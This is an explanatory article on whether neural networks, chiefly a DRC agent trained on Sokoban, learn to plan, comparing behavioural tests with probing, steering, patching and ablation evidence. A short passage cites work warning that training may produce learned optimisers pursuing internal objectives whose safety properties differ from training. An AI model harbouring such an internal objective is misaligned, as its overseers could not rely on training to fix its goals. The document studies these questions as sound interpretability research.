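# Behavioural signs of planning in neural networks, and whether they match the internal evidence

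## What is planning inside a neural network, and what counts as evidence of it?

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means working out a course of action before carrying it out. Some game-playing systems, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero and MuZero, plan because their designers combined a neural network with a hand-written search procedure, which steps through possible continuations of the game and compares where they lead. Many other networks use layers of arithmetic to turn a description of the present situation into an action, and nothing in their design makes them look ahead. There is now a good deal of evidence that some of them learn to plan anyway.

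Researchers gather evidence of planning in two ways. They can look for behavioural signatures, which are patterns in what a system does that planning predicts more strongly than a simpler explanation does. They can also collect mechanistic evidence from the network's activations (the numbers it computes while it runs) and its weights (the numbers set by training). Checking whether the two kinds of evidence agree requires a definition of planning that applies to a system nobody designed to plan.

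### Plans, search and heuristic policies

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) give a working definition in which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them guide its actions. The definition covers planning while the agent is deciding what to do. It excludes "background planning", in which an agent practises in a model of its environment during training and may later act without forethought.

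This is close to older definitions. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal, and the neuroscientists Mattar and Lengyel describe it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, usually also requires the agent to consult an explicit world model, a component that predicts what follows from each action. Bush and colleagues still require the agent to predict consequences, but they accept any method of doing so. Under the stricter definition, the networks in question could not count as planning, because they have no explicit world model.

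Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish having a plan from searching for one, though the word "planning" is often used for both. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A network "causally represents" a plan if a simple model can predict those actions from the network's internal state with reasonable accuracy, and if editing that state changes the actions to match. Search is the process of generating several possible plans or parts of plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the best. A person can have a plan without searching for one, for example by following a friend's directions across town.

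The alternative to both is a heuristic policy, a learned rule that maps the present situation to an action without working out future steps. A crude example is "Push the nearest box towards the nearest free target, unless a wall is behind it". A network with a million weights can hold thousands of far subtler rules, which together may let it play very well.

The boundaries between these terms are not sharp. A network that holds one plan at a time and keeps repairing it has a plan but does no search in the sense just given, and whether it "evaluates" anything depends on how broadly one reads that word. This ambiguity arises with real networks. Bush and colleagues concluded that their network's method resembles a search running forwards and backwards at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network of the same design and concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search. They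 found no internal score for competing plans and no sign that the network held several plans at once. The disagreement is partly about how the network works and partly about what "search" means, so it helps to keep "plan" and "search" separate.

### Sokoban and the DRC agent

Both groups worked with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player moves around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The usual research version has a playable area of eight squares by eight, with four boxes and four targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull one. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level is lost, perhaps with dozens of moves left before the time limit. The game is attractive for studying planning because a move can look like progress and still make the puzzle unsolvable. In its general form, Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete,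 meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent design that most of this research examines, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). An LSTM is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory and updates it as new input arrives. A ConvLSTM, the convolutional version, arranges this memory as a grid that matches the board, so each square has its own set of numbers, 32 per layer in the agents discussed here. Each square's update depends mainly on that square and its immediate neighbours, and uses the same weights everywhere. A pooled summary of the whole grid carries some information across longer distances.

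DRC(3,3) means a stack of three such layers that runs three times before every action. Each run is called a tick. The top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick, so the network performs nine layers of computation in sequence for each move. It also keeps its memory from one move to the next, so it could in principle build a plan over several moves. The network has about 1.29 million weights, which is small by current standards.

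Guez and colleagues trained the network "model-free". The agent received a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 for each box it pushed off a target, and a small amount for every step. The training algorithm made actions more likely when they led to more reward than expected. Training never required the network to predict the next board, and no part of it was designed to do so.

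The "medium" set of Sokoban levels consists of those that a small one-layer DRC, with its memory wiped at every step, failed ten times. The "hard" set consists of levels that a DRC(3,3) failed ten times. The memory-wiped network still solved around 95% of the ordinary levels, so most of them do not need a plan that persists from move to move, and a high score on them is weak evidence of such a plan.

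### Measuring planning from the outside

Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach, treating planning as a property of how an agent interacts with its environment. They did not look inside their network, and argued that they did not need to. In their view, many definitions of planning refer to a mechanism, explicit look-ahead with a model, when what matters is its effect, foresight. If a deep network learned from examples to imitate a planning program almost perfectly, they thought a definition should not exclude it just because it worked differently. They proposed that a planner should generalise easily to new situations, learn from relatively little data, and make good use of extra time to think.

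Generalisation suggests planning because the number of possible Sokoban boards is astronomical, and a network that merely associates boards with moves will struggle on boards unlike those it was trained on. A planner can work out the answer on the spot. Data efficiency suggests planning for a similar reason, since the rules of a game are easier to learn than the right move in every position.

Guez and colleagues tested this by training DRC(3,3) and the much smaller DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, on restricted sets of levels and then trying both on new ones. With 10,000 training levels, the gap between the shares of training and test levels solved was 6.5% for the larger network and 33.5% for the smaller. When the agents were given boards with seven boxes, more than they had seen in training, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%. The larger network also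 learned quickly. After 20 million steps of training on the full set, it solved 80% of test levels, compared with 25% for a plain convolutional network. The DRC networks also solved more levels when given extra thinking time.

These are impressive results. How much do they say about planning? Less than one might hope, for several reasons.

The comparison between the two networks confounds planning with size. DRC(3,3) has about 300,000 more weights than DRC(1,1) and does about three times as much computation. When Guez and colleagues trained both simply to imitate an expert, the larger one again generalised better, and they linked this to findings that a network's architecture and data drive generalisation. An advantage that appears across training methods may well come from the architecture, whatever algorithm the network has learned.

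The I2A agent, an earlier design, plans by construction, using an explicit learned model to simulate moves ahead. Yet its reported loss on seven boxes was 34%, worse than either DRC. If a built-in planner can do this badly, the test is measuring something other than the presence of planning, most likely the quality of the resulting policy. Taufeeque and colleagues also reported in 2024 that a smaller DRC, the DRC(1,1), trained on the full set of levels, gave results similar to the larger network's, including a plan that affects its actions. Poor generalisation from 10,000 levels therefore does not show that a network of this kind cannot plan.

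Final scores are even less useful for telling whether a network plans. After a billion steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of ordinary test levels and the plain convolutional network solved 92%.

One can still adopt the behaviourist position as a definition and call anything that generalises this well a planner. But calling a network a planner in this sense is no longer a hypothesis about how it works, and it gives little help in predicting what the network will do on a board where its usual methods fail.

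### Reading and altering the inside

The simplest tool for finding out what a network represents is a probe, a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some fact from the network's activations. Bush and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for each square of the Sokoban board, in which direction the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. The probe computed a weighted sum of the square's 32 activations for each of five answers (up, down, left, right, never) and picked the answer with the highest sum. Each answer had its own 32 weights, so the probe had 160 parameters in all.

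Accuracy would be misleading here because the correct label for most squares is "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time without having found anything. Researchers therefore use the F1 score. For the label "up", precision P is the share of the probe's "up" predictions that are correct, and recall R is the share of true "up" squares that the probe correctly identifies. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if P and R are both high. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

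For box pushes, the probe on the network's second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on each of the four directions. A baseline probe given only the raw contents of the same square scored 0.96 on "never" and zero on three of the directions. This baseline is very easy to beat, because one square of a board contains little information about a box's route. A fairer comparison gives both probes a three-by-three patch. The baseline then reached about 0.4 on the directions, while the probe on the network still scored above 0.91.

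So the information is there, in a form that a very simple model can extract, but the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists several ways in which a successful probe can mislead. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may ignore it. The probe may have learned to detect something that merely correlates with the target. A powerful probe may compute the answer itself. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also relays the warning that complex probes may infer features that the network does not use.

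This last worry applies especially to plans. Sokoban has no randomness, and neither does a trained agent that always takes its top-rated action, so the present state determines everything that follows. A large enough probe could in principle work out the agent's future moves from the board. The result of Bush and colleagues is interesting because their probe needed only 160 parameters. A common safeguard is a control task, in which researchers measure how well the probe learns random labels. Only the margin above that score counts as evidence that the network itself encodes the information.

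A probe's failure is also ambiguous. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's action a fixed number of steps ahead, and these probes did only slightly better than their baseline. The researchers took this to falsify the idea that the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, one for each future step. Strictly, the result only counts against a list stored in linear form, but the positive result for squares makes their reading more likely.

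Showing that a network uses a representation, and doesn't merely contain it, requires intervention. One method is steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations during a run and observing what the agent does. Bush and colleagues added the weights their probe had learned for "never" at the squares of a short route, and the weights for a direction at the start of a longer one. They tested this on 200 hand-designed levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. When they steered at the third layer, the agent took the long walk in 98.8% of cases and pushed the box the long way in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The 27.8% figure shows why controls are needed, since disrupting a network sometimes produces the intended behaviour whatever vector is added.

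Results on standard difficult levels were more mixed, and they include the clearest example of a probe that predicts fairly well but rarely works for steering. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained one probe to predict the direction of boxes and another to predict the direction of the agent. The box probe had an F1 of 86.4 (out of 100), and steering with it changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The agent probe had an F1 of 72.3, but steering with it worked in only 7.1% of cases.

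A weak causal effect may mean that the network hardly uses its representation of where the agent will walk, or that the experimenters measured the effect at the wrong time. A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), suggests the second explanation. It traced the plan to particular channels of the network's memory, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the channels for the agent's own movement affect its actions only when it is not pushing a box, and their measurements had not separated those moments from the rest. This would also explain why Bush and colleagues had such success with levels where the agent simply had a choice of walks.

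Steering has a further weakness. The added vector is artificial, and Barez and colleagues note that it may change several features at once or work through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Activation patching reduces this problem by borrowing activity from a real run. Suppose two boards are identical except that on one of them a wall blocks the short route. The researcher runs the network on both, copies the activations of one component from the second run into the first, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The effect is a simple difference,

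effect = M(original run) − M(patched run),

where M is some measure of the output, such as how strongly the network favours the first step of the short route. If the patch makes that preference collapse, the component carries information about the wall that the choice depends on. The result holds for that pair of boards and that choice of M. It says where the information travels and very little about what the network does with it.

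Ablation means disabling part of a network and measuring how its performance changes. In a 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues sorted the network's 96 memory channels into 59 that appeared to store the plan and 37 that did not. They then set one group's stored values to zero and let the network recompute them from the current board alone, which erased anything the group had retained from earlier steps. Doing this to the plan channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the others cut it by 10.5%. Because the plan group was larger, they repeated the test with 37 randomly chosen plan channels, and performance still fell by 41.3%.

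How to interpret an ablation depends on exactly what it removes. Eight of the 37 supposedly unimportant channels hold the agent's next action, and steering those eight controlled the agent's move about 99% of the time. They survive this ablation because the network can refill them at every step, so the experiment is evidence about memory rather than about each channel's importance. An ablation with no effect is even weaker evidence, because a network may hold the same information in two places or have another way to reach the same answer.

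### Why neither kind of evidence is enough alone

Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can give identical outputs for identical inputs but compute them in quite different ways. This limits any purely behavioural argument for planning. A large enough collection of heuristics could produce any list of planner-like behaviours, and that explanation is worth taking seriously in a game with 900,000 training levels.

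Internal tools can establish that a network holds a plan and that editing the plan changes a move. They do not by themselves show how much of the agent's success on an ordinary level comes from the plan, or whether the mechanism keeps working on boards unlike those in the experiment. Researchers may also find one real pathway and miss others. The best check on a proposed mechanism is to use it to predict something the agent will do, preferably something a heuristic policy would not, and then test that prediction. Behavioural evidence is much more informative when it tests a specific mechanism than when it is used as a substitute for identifying one.

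The distinction also matters for AI risk. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) warns that training may produce a network that itself searches for whatever scores high on an objective represented inside it, and that the safety properties of the training process may not carry over to such a network. Under the paper's definition, a system can behave in a way that maximises some objective without being this kind of optimiser, so finding out whether training has produced one requires knowing how the network makes its choices.

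## What behaviour does a known planning mechanism predict?

Predicting how a planner will behave requires a fairly detailed account of how it plans. Nobody has one for most networks that seem to plan, but the DRC agent is an exception. Researchers can read its plan square by square, change it, and trace many of the weights that build it. They still disagree about whether the process is search, but they know enough to predict how extra time, a longer route or a blocked path should affect the agent's play.

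### The plan inside the Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues probed for the next box push off each square and for the direction from which the agent will next step onto that square. At the second layer, the probes for the agent's steps scored about 0.82 on each direction, somewhat below the probes for box pushes. A probe given only the square's raw contents scored zero on three of the four step directions and 0.23 on the other.

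When the probes' predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, with a path for the agent to walk in between. The arrows often contain mistakes, more in the agent's path than in the box routes, and mostly where the agent is not pushing a box. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network plans the box routes first and then the agent's path between them. The plan also extends far ahead. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, in a game with a limit of 120 steps.

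Editing this map changes what the agent does, as the steering experiments with a short and a long route showed. The success rates given earlier, 98.8% for walks and 80.6% for boxes, come from the third layer, where they were highest. At the first layer, the same edits rerouted walks 94.6% of the time but boxes only 56.2%, while random vectors rerouted boxes 31.5% of the time. For walks at the third layer, the standard deviation of the random results was 37.9 points, larger than their average, so some random vectors sent the agent the long way round quite often. The third-layer result for boxes, where random vectors rarely worked, is therefore the clearest evidence that the content of the edit matters.

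Bush and colleagues also tested how the plan relates to thinking time. They built 200 levels with a box and a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target at its far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor. Without thinking steps, in which the agent sees the board and computes but does not move, it solved none of these levels. With a few, it solved most of them. The researchers then left out the thinking steps and instead wrote a missing piece of the plan into the activations, either a step by the agent into the corridor's mouth or a push that moved the near box out of the way. With the right layer and strength of edit, the agent solved levels it would otherwise have failed. A small edit to the plan could therefore replace the extra computation on these levels, though that computation may do other things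 too.

The researchers had designed all these levels by hand, and the levels were simple. On standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues got the lower scores reported earlier, 49.3% for the box probe and 7.1% for the agent probe. Part of the shortfall comes from the test, because an arbitrary new direction for a box is often a blunder, such as pushing it against a wall it can never leave. The agent tended not to make such pushes even when the edit called for them. The researchers therefore also computed a best-case score, which counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious blunder. On this measure the box probe reached 82.5% and the agent probe 20.7%. The measure is generous because it allows three attempts, but it is probably the fairer guide to whether the network uses its box plan.

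Once the researchers stopped steering the agent towards a poor route, it usually worked out a better one and followed that. This suggests that the network keeps rebuilding its plan as it goes, which affects how we should expect it to behave when the board changes.

By 2025, much the same group, Taufeeque and colleagues, could edit individual memory channels directly, without probes. They got the agent to take an alternative action in 86.3% of cases when they edited the channels for box movement, and in 53.2% when they edited those for agent movement. They think the older probes had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, and a probe that does this can predict the plan well but be poor at changing it.

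### How the network builds the plan

Each memory channel works as a map of the board. In a "push right" channel, a high number on a square means a box there will go right. Taufeeque and colleagues call these path channels. They found 20 for box pushes, 10 for the agent's own steps, and 29 that combine several directions.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps ten to fifty. This lets the network plan two pushes off the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the later push until the agent has made the earlier one. The later push then appears in a short-term channel.

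The network builds routes with convolutional kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the old values of that square and those around it. The researchers worked out the procedure largely by reading these weights, then tested parts of the procedure by altering the weights or the activations.

Routes start at both ends. One set of kernels responds to the boxes, the targets and the agent, and switches on a few squares next to each. These squares lead away from boxes and towards targets. At this point, the map contains short pieces of route with gaps between them.

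"Plan extension kernels" then lengthen the stubs. In a push-right channel, the forward kernel raises the value of the square to the right of an active one, because a box pushed right will be there next. The backward kernel raises the square to the left, where the box would have had to come from. If we ignore the gates that the network uses to scale these sums, the update for square x in a row is roughly

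R_new(x) = g( f·R(x − 1) + b·R(x + 1) + e(x) ).

Here R is the push-right channel, and f and b are the positive weights of the forward and backward kernels. The term e(x) is the board's contribution at that square, and g keeps the result within bounds without changing its sign. Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. Their weights are smaller, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them.

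These kernels encode where a box ends up after each push, which is part of a model of the game. The network was never explicitly trained to learn such a model.

Walls, boxes and targets limit the growth. At a target, the board's contribution cancels activity that would otherwise spread past it. At a wall, that contribution can be strongly negative, which makes the network backtrack. If e(x) is negative enough to push R(x) below zero, the kernels that extended the route now erase it, because their positive weights f and b spread the negative value to the neighbouring squares and from there along the route.

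Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a 20-by-20 level. A route growing backwards from the target reached a junction and went straight on, since the weights favour straight lines. It ran into a wall, turned, and ran into another. A negative value then spread back along the route, weakening it as far as the junction, where the other branch could start to grow. That branch eventually met the route coming from the box. When the researchers flipped the sign of the negative values near the wall, the network's route went straight through the wall.

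They repeated this intervention on moments from 512 levels when a planned square next to a negative square lost more than half its value. Flipping the sign prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels. That explanation is plausible, but they did not separate out those cases, so the evidence for pruning is considerably stronger for distant moves than for imminent ones.

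If more than one usable route remains, the network normally keeps only one. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, and the strongest wins. On a level with two equally good routes for a box, both appeared with similar strength at the first tick, and one was dominant within two steps. When the researchers set the suppressing weights to zero, both routes stayed active. Long-term channels are not part of this competition, so a push planned for later can survive it.

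The agent's channels copy the box routes, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box it pushes, and add the walks between boxes. Another group of channels picks out the direction on the agent's square, which becomes the next move. After each move, the new view of the board cancels the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

Path channels and extension kernels also appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting points, and most of those networks also showed the mutual suppression. In the main network, the suppression formed within the first 19 million of two billion training steps.

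Twenty-one channels have no clear interpretation, and the researchers cannot yet explain when the agent leaves one box partway along its route to work on another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. I would therefore trust the mechanism more for predicting how long a route takes to form than for predicting which route the agent will choose.

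### Is this search?

Bush and colleagues based their view on how the network's plans take shape. They saw routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several in the same tick. Routes disappeared when they proved impossible, and boxes switched targets when two routes led to the same one. They likened this to parallel bidirectional search. An ordinary search program extends one position at a time, whereas this network can extend routes all over the board at once.

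Even on boards with no agent, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets, which is hard to explain if the map only records habits about what the agent does next. On some of these boards the plan later disappeared, and nobody has explained why. This part of the evidence consists of selected examples, though, and pictures of one route replacing another do not show why the network dropped the first.

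In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for two traces that a search might leave. The first was a value for each candidate plan. A probe with access to the whole board recovered the network's overall estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but it could probably do so by counting the squares the agent was going to visit. Probes given one square at a time did worse, and the researchers found no pattern in them that matched the values of different plans. The second trace was extra thinking steps on levels that need more search. The number of steps a level required was only weakly related to the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm.

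They seem right to have low confidence in concluding from this that the network does not search. Levels that are hard for A* need not be hard for a process that extends routes everywhere at once. If the network compares routes locally, square by square, it may not compute a value for a whole plan, in which case there would be none to find.

The 2025 study supports the local version. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels behave somewhat like a Q function, which in reinforcement learning estimates how good an action is in a given situation. Targets contribute positive values and obstacles negative ones. These values spread along routes, and the network selects the stronger route.

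The agent loses 0.1 reward with every step, so a true Q function would give a longer route a lower value, but the path channels do not account for length in this way. The network usually chooses shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner. To test this, the researchers set up a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and preset the network's memory so that each route was two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two, the network chose the shorter one.

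The network fits the definition of search used here because it generates several parts of plans, removes those that run into obstacles, and keeps the strongest. A stricter definition would require it to compare complete solutions by how good they are. Nobody has found it doing this, and the experiment with the two preset routes suggests that it doesn't, at least for a single box. Bush and colleagues' account of how routes form is therefore compatible with the 2024 study's claim that the network doesn't compare whole plans.

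Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimiser, the term Hubinger and colleagues introduced for the learned optimisers they warn about. Using this term requires treating the path activations as an objective. The activations steer the choice between routes, but a process that can prefer a worse route because it was closer to completion is at best a weak example of optimising.

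### Predictions for four mechanisms

The table compares the DRC's mechanism with a heuristic policy and two other ways of looking ahead, tree search and fixed-depth look-ahead. Tree search is built into programs such as AlphaZero. In fixed-depth look-ahead, a network works out some future moves within a single forward pass, then starts from scratch at the next move. The entries follow from how each mechanism works and assume that a system uses only that mechanism.

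| Mechanism | Extra computation | Look-ahead depth | Delay before acting | Replanning after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan extension from both ends | Helps until the route is complete; longer routes need proportionately more | Grows steadily with each tick, until the plan fades | Useful before an irreversible push, above all on long routes | Takes several ticks; the network may miss a new short cut if it already has a complete route |
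| Tree search | Keeps helping, with shrinking returns | Grows with the logarithm of computation | Useful when the best move is unclear | Copes equally with blocked routes and new short cuts if it searches afresh |
| Fixed-depth look-ahead in one forward pass | No effect | Has a limit set by the network's layers | No benefit | Happens by the next move, with no trace of the old plan |
| Heuristic policy | No effect without memory; with memory, perhaps a gain unrelated to route length | Has no limit in moves; success depends on similarity to training | No benefit to the decision | Happens by the next move, but works only if the new situation resembles training |

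Extra computation should help both plan extension and tree search, so a simple improvement cannot tell them apart. The shape of the improvement might. With b possible moves at each turn, a tree search that looks d moves ahead faces up to b^d sequences. If it can examine N sequences, it reaches a depth of about

d = log N / log b.

Sokoban allows at most four moves at a time. Looking one move further can therefore take four times as much computation, and looking 12 moves ahead could mean checking about 17 million sequences. Good search programs skip most of these, but the computation still tends to multiply with each extra move. Plan extension avoids this growth because all squares update together, and a route one square longer takes only a fraction of a tick more.

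A heuristic policy could also improve with extra thinking time if the network has memory. For example, the memory starts blank and may need a few steps to reach a state where the learned rules work well. This would help on short and long routes alike. A gain from extra time is therefore modest evidence of planning, and a need for more time on longer routes is better evidence.

A network can have a plan yet gain nothing from extra thinking time, so the absence of a gain is not evidence that there is no plan. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a network without memory that passes each board through a stack of layers once. A probe on its activations predicted the direction of future box pushes with an F1 of 84.5 out of 100, close to the score for the DRC. The plan formed across the early and middle layers and did not improve from one step to the next. Showing this network the same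 board again cannot help, because it will repeat the same calculation. The chess network Leela also chooses a move in a single pass, so depth is more useful to measure there than thinking time.

Plan extension implies that waiting would help the agent in certain positions, but not that the agent will wait. That depends on whether training rewarded waiting enough to outweigh the penalty for each step. If the agent does wait, it should do so early in a level and before pushes it cannot undo, and its plan should improve while it waits. An agent with a heuristic policy might also wander, but this should not improve its next decision.

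The DRC's mechanism predicts that the network will replan more readily when its planned route is blocked than when a shorter one opens. A new wall on the planned route introduces a negative value, which spreads along the route and weakens it, so that another can replace it. When a wall disappears and opens a short cut, nothing weakens the existing route. It suppresses the new route, which may never take over. A tree search that starts afresh at every move would not favour its earlier plan in this way. Fixed-depth look-ahead and a heuristic policy would both respond at once, so telling them apart would require testing changes that training is unlikely to have covered.

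### A worked example of route length

An idealised case makes the prediction about extra computation more exact. Suppose that a box has to travel along a route of L squares, and that the route grows by one square per tick from each end. The network runs three ticks per step, so the two ends together cover six squares per step. It always completes one step of computation before its first move, and only the steps beyond that count as thinking steps. The number it needs is

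T = max(0, ⌈L/6⌉ − 1),

where the brackets mean rounding up. A route of 6 squares needs no thinking steps, one of 12 needs one, and one of 24 needs three. If the route grew from one end only, at the same speed, the 6 in the formula would become a 3, and the same routes would need one, three and seven.

The agent may not have to stand still for all of this, because it can keep computing while it walks. If it takes w harmless steps before its first irreversible push, it needs only max(0, ⌈L/6⌉ − 1 − w) thinking steps. For a route of 24 squares, it needs none if it has three squares to walk first. A fair test has to control for this, for example by starting the agent right next to the box.

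The speed of one square per tick is assumed for convenience. Growth could in principle be faster, because activity can move one square per convolution and each step includes nine convolutions in sequence, but it may be slower in practice. On a 20-by-20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw plans extend 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. That is about two squares per step from each end, or four in total, compared with six in the idealised case.

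The closest measurement comes from corridor levels in which the agent did start next to the box. Bush and colleagues varied the length of the corridor and recorded how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half the levels:

| Corridor length (squares) | Thinking steps needed | Prediction at 6 squares per step | Prediction at 4 squares per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
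| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

A speed of four squares per step fits all four lengths, but there are only four data points, and several nearby speeds would fit them about as well. Besides the route of a box, the agent's own path matters here, and it seemed to grow mainly backwards from the far end of the corridor. The match with the speed on the larger level may be a coincidence.

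The steady increase is more informative than the exact speed. Plan extension predicts it, and neither a fixed-depth calculation nor a memory that simply needs time to settle would explain it. It is weaker evidence against tree search. A corridor offers few choices, so the number of possibilities would not grow as rapidly as usual, and the computation a tree search needs might also rise fairly steadily. Levels with routes of the same length but different numbers of side branches would better distinguish plan extension from tree search.

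The formula also implies that enough thinking time will complete a route of any length, which is false for the real network. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested it on zigzag levels of different sizes, after replacing its output layers with a probe that could handle larger boards. It solved levels up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on every larger one, however many thinking steps it had. The later study found that the plan's activations faded as the route grew longer on another large level, which probably explains these failures. When Taufeeque and colleagues then multiplied the weights that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. Larger multipliers could extend plans further, but they could also leave the network stuck on a wrong route, with its activations changing chaotically from step to step.

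## Does extra computation improve performance where a plan has been found inside?

Extra computation usually improves performance modestly in Sokoban. The DRC agent solves about five percentage points more of the medium levels when it gets a few thinking steps before its first move, and the plan in its memory improves during those steps. But the gain is an unreliable sign of planning, because some networks that solve mazes gain a great deal without comparing routes. Some networks with a readable plan also gain almost nothing from repeated input.

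### The thinking-step experiments

Guez and colleagues ran the test first, on networks they had already trained. For up to ten steps at the start of each level, they replaced the agent's action with one that did nothing, so the network processed the same board repeatedly. They tested five networks on the same 5,000 medium levels. The DRC agents solved about 5% more of the levels, while a plain LSTM, whose memory has no map-like layout, did not improve.

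So memory and repetition are not enough to produce a gain. But the plain LSTM is a weak control for planning, because networks of this type play Sokoban badly. Even a larger version, with three layers and three ticks, solved only 74% of ordinary levels after a billion training steps, compared with 99% for DRC(3,3). Guez and colleagues also did not look inside the plain LSTM, so it may have failed to improve because it had no plan or because it was generally poor at the game.

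Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for two billion steps and reported in 2024 that six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, while performance dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. Their 2025 paper gives the same 4.7% gain for ten repetitions of the first board, but the discrepancy probably matters little. In *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues say the gain levels off after about six steps.

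Six thinking steps raised the share of medium levels the agent solved from 76.6% to 81.3%, though it did worse on some levels. Of all medium levels, 6.87% went from failed to solved and 2.23% went from solved to failed. These were, respectively, about 29% of the levels it failed without the extra steps and about 3% of those it solved without them. The agent also finished another 19% of levels in fewer moves, and 5% in more.

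Judging by the losses, perhaps two of the nearly seven points gained with thinking time are luck. Thinking time could turn some failures into successes merely by making the agent play each level differently, but it would then turn about as many successes into failures. The net gain of more than four and a half points is too large to explain this way.

Bush and colleagues found the same effect in an agent they had trained for 250 million steps, an eighth as long. They gave it between zero and five thinking steps on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels, and it solved more of both when it had thinking steps.

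Extra thinking steps helped less consistently on puzzles from outside the training set, many of which were larger. Taufeeque and colleagues tried up to 128 steps on collections of levels from a Sokoban website, using the version of their network that can handle bigger boards. In most collections, two to four steps helped somewhat, but more did not. One level needed 128 steps. The network solved another with anything from 0 to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more.

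A well-designed search program keeps the best solution it has found, so more time should not make its answer worse. Learned networks often lack this property. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "overthinking" for the way a network can improve over its first iterations and then get worse after many more. The paper's remedy was to keep a copy of the problem in memory so that the network could not lose it. The DRC already receives the board at every layer on every tick, so losing the board is unlikely to explain its decline. More plausibly, long runs of identical input push its activations into states that were rare in training.

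### What happens to the plan during the extra steps

Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps (15 ticks) and read its plan after each tick. At all three layers, the plan became steadily better at predicting where the agent would later walk and push boxes, averaged over 1,000 episodes. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) saw a similar rise. They also measured the plan's length by adding up the unbroken chains of predicted pushes that started at boxes. The chains grew over the first few steps, including between ticks within a single step.

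Part of this rise could come from the probes. Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five steps of every level out of their probe's training data because the plan was still forming then. The probe might score badly on early activity because it wasn't trained on any. But Bush and colleagues also found the rise, and they trained their probes on whole episodes, though only on the last tick of each step, so the rise is unlikely to be just an artefact of how the researchers fitted the probes.

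A more important limitation is that the F1 score compares the plan with what the agent goes on to do, not with a correct solution. A rising score means the network is settling on the plan it will follow, which could be a bad one. The evidence that the later plan is also better comes from how many levels the agent solves.

Two other agents show that extra computation can improve an agent's internal plan but add little to its performance. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(9,1), with nine layers and one tick per step, and a DRC(1,9), with one layer and nine ticks. Both perform nine layers of computation in sequence for each move, as DRC(3,3) does. Both have a readable plan that becomes more accurate during thinking steps, and steering with the probes' vectors changes what both agents do. With five thinking steps, DRC(9,1) solved 5.3% more medium levels, but DRC(1,9) solved only 0.8% more.

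| Network | Plan that steering can change | Plan improves with repeated input | Extra medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3), Taufeeque and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 4.7% with 6 steps |
| DRC(9,1), Bush and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 5.3% with 5 steps |
| DRC(1,9), Bush and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 0.8% with 5 steps |
| ResNet, Bush and colleagues | Yes | No, because it has no memory | None possible |
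| Plain LSTM, Guez and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | None with up to 10 steps |

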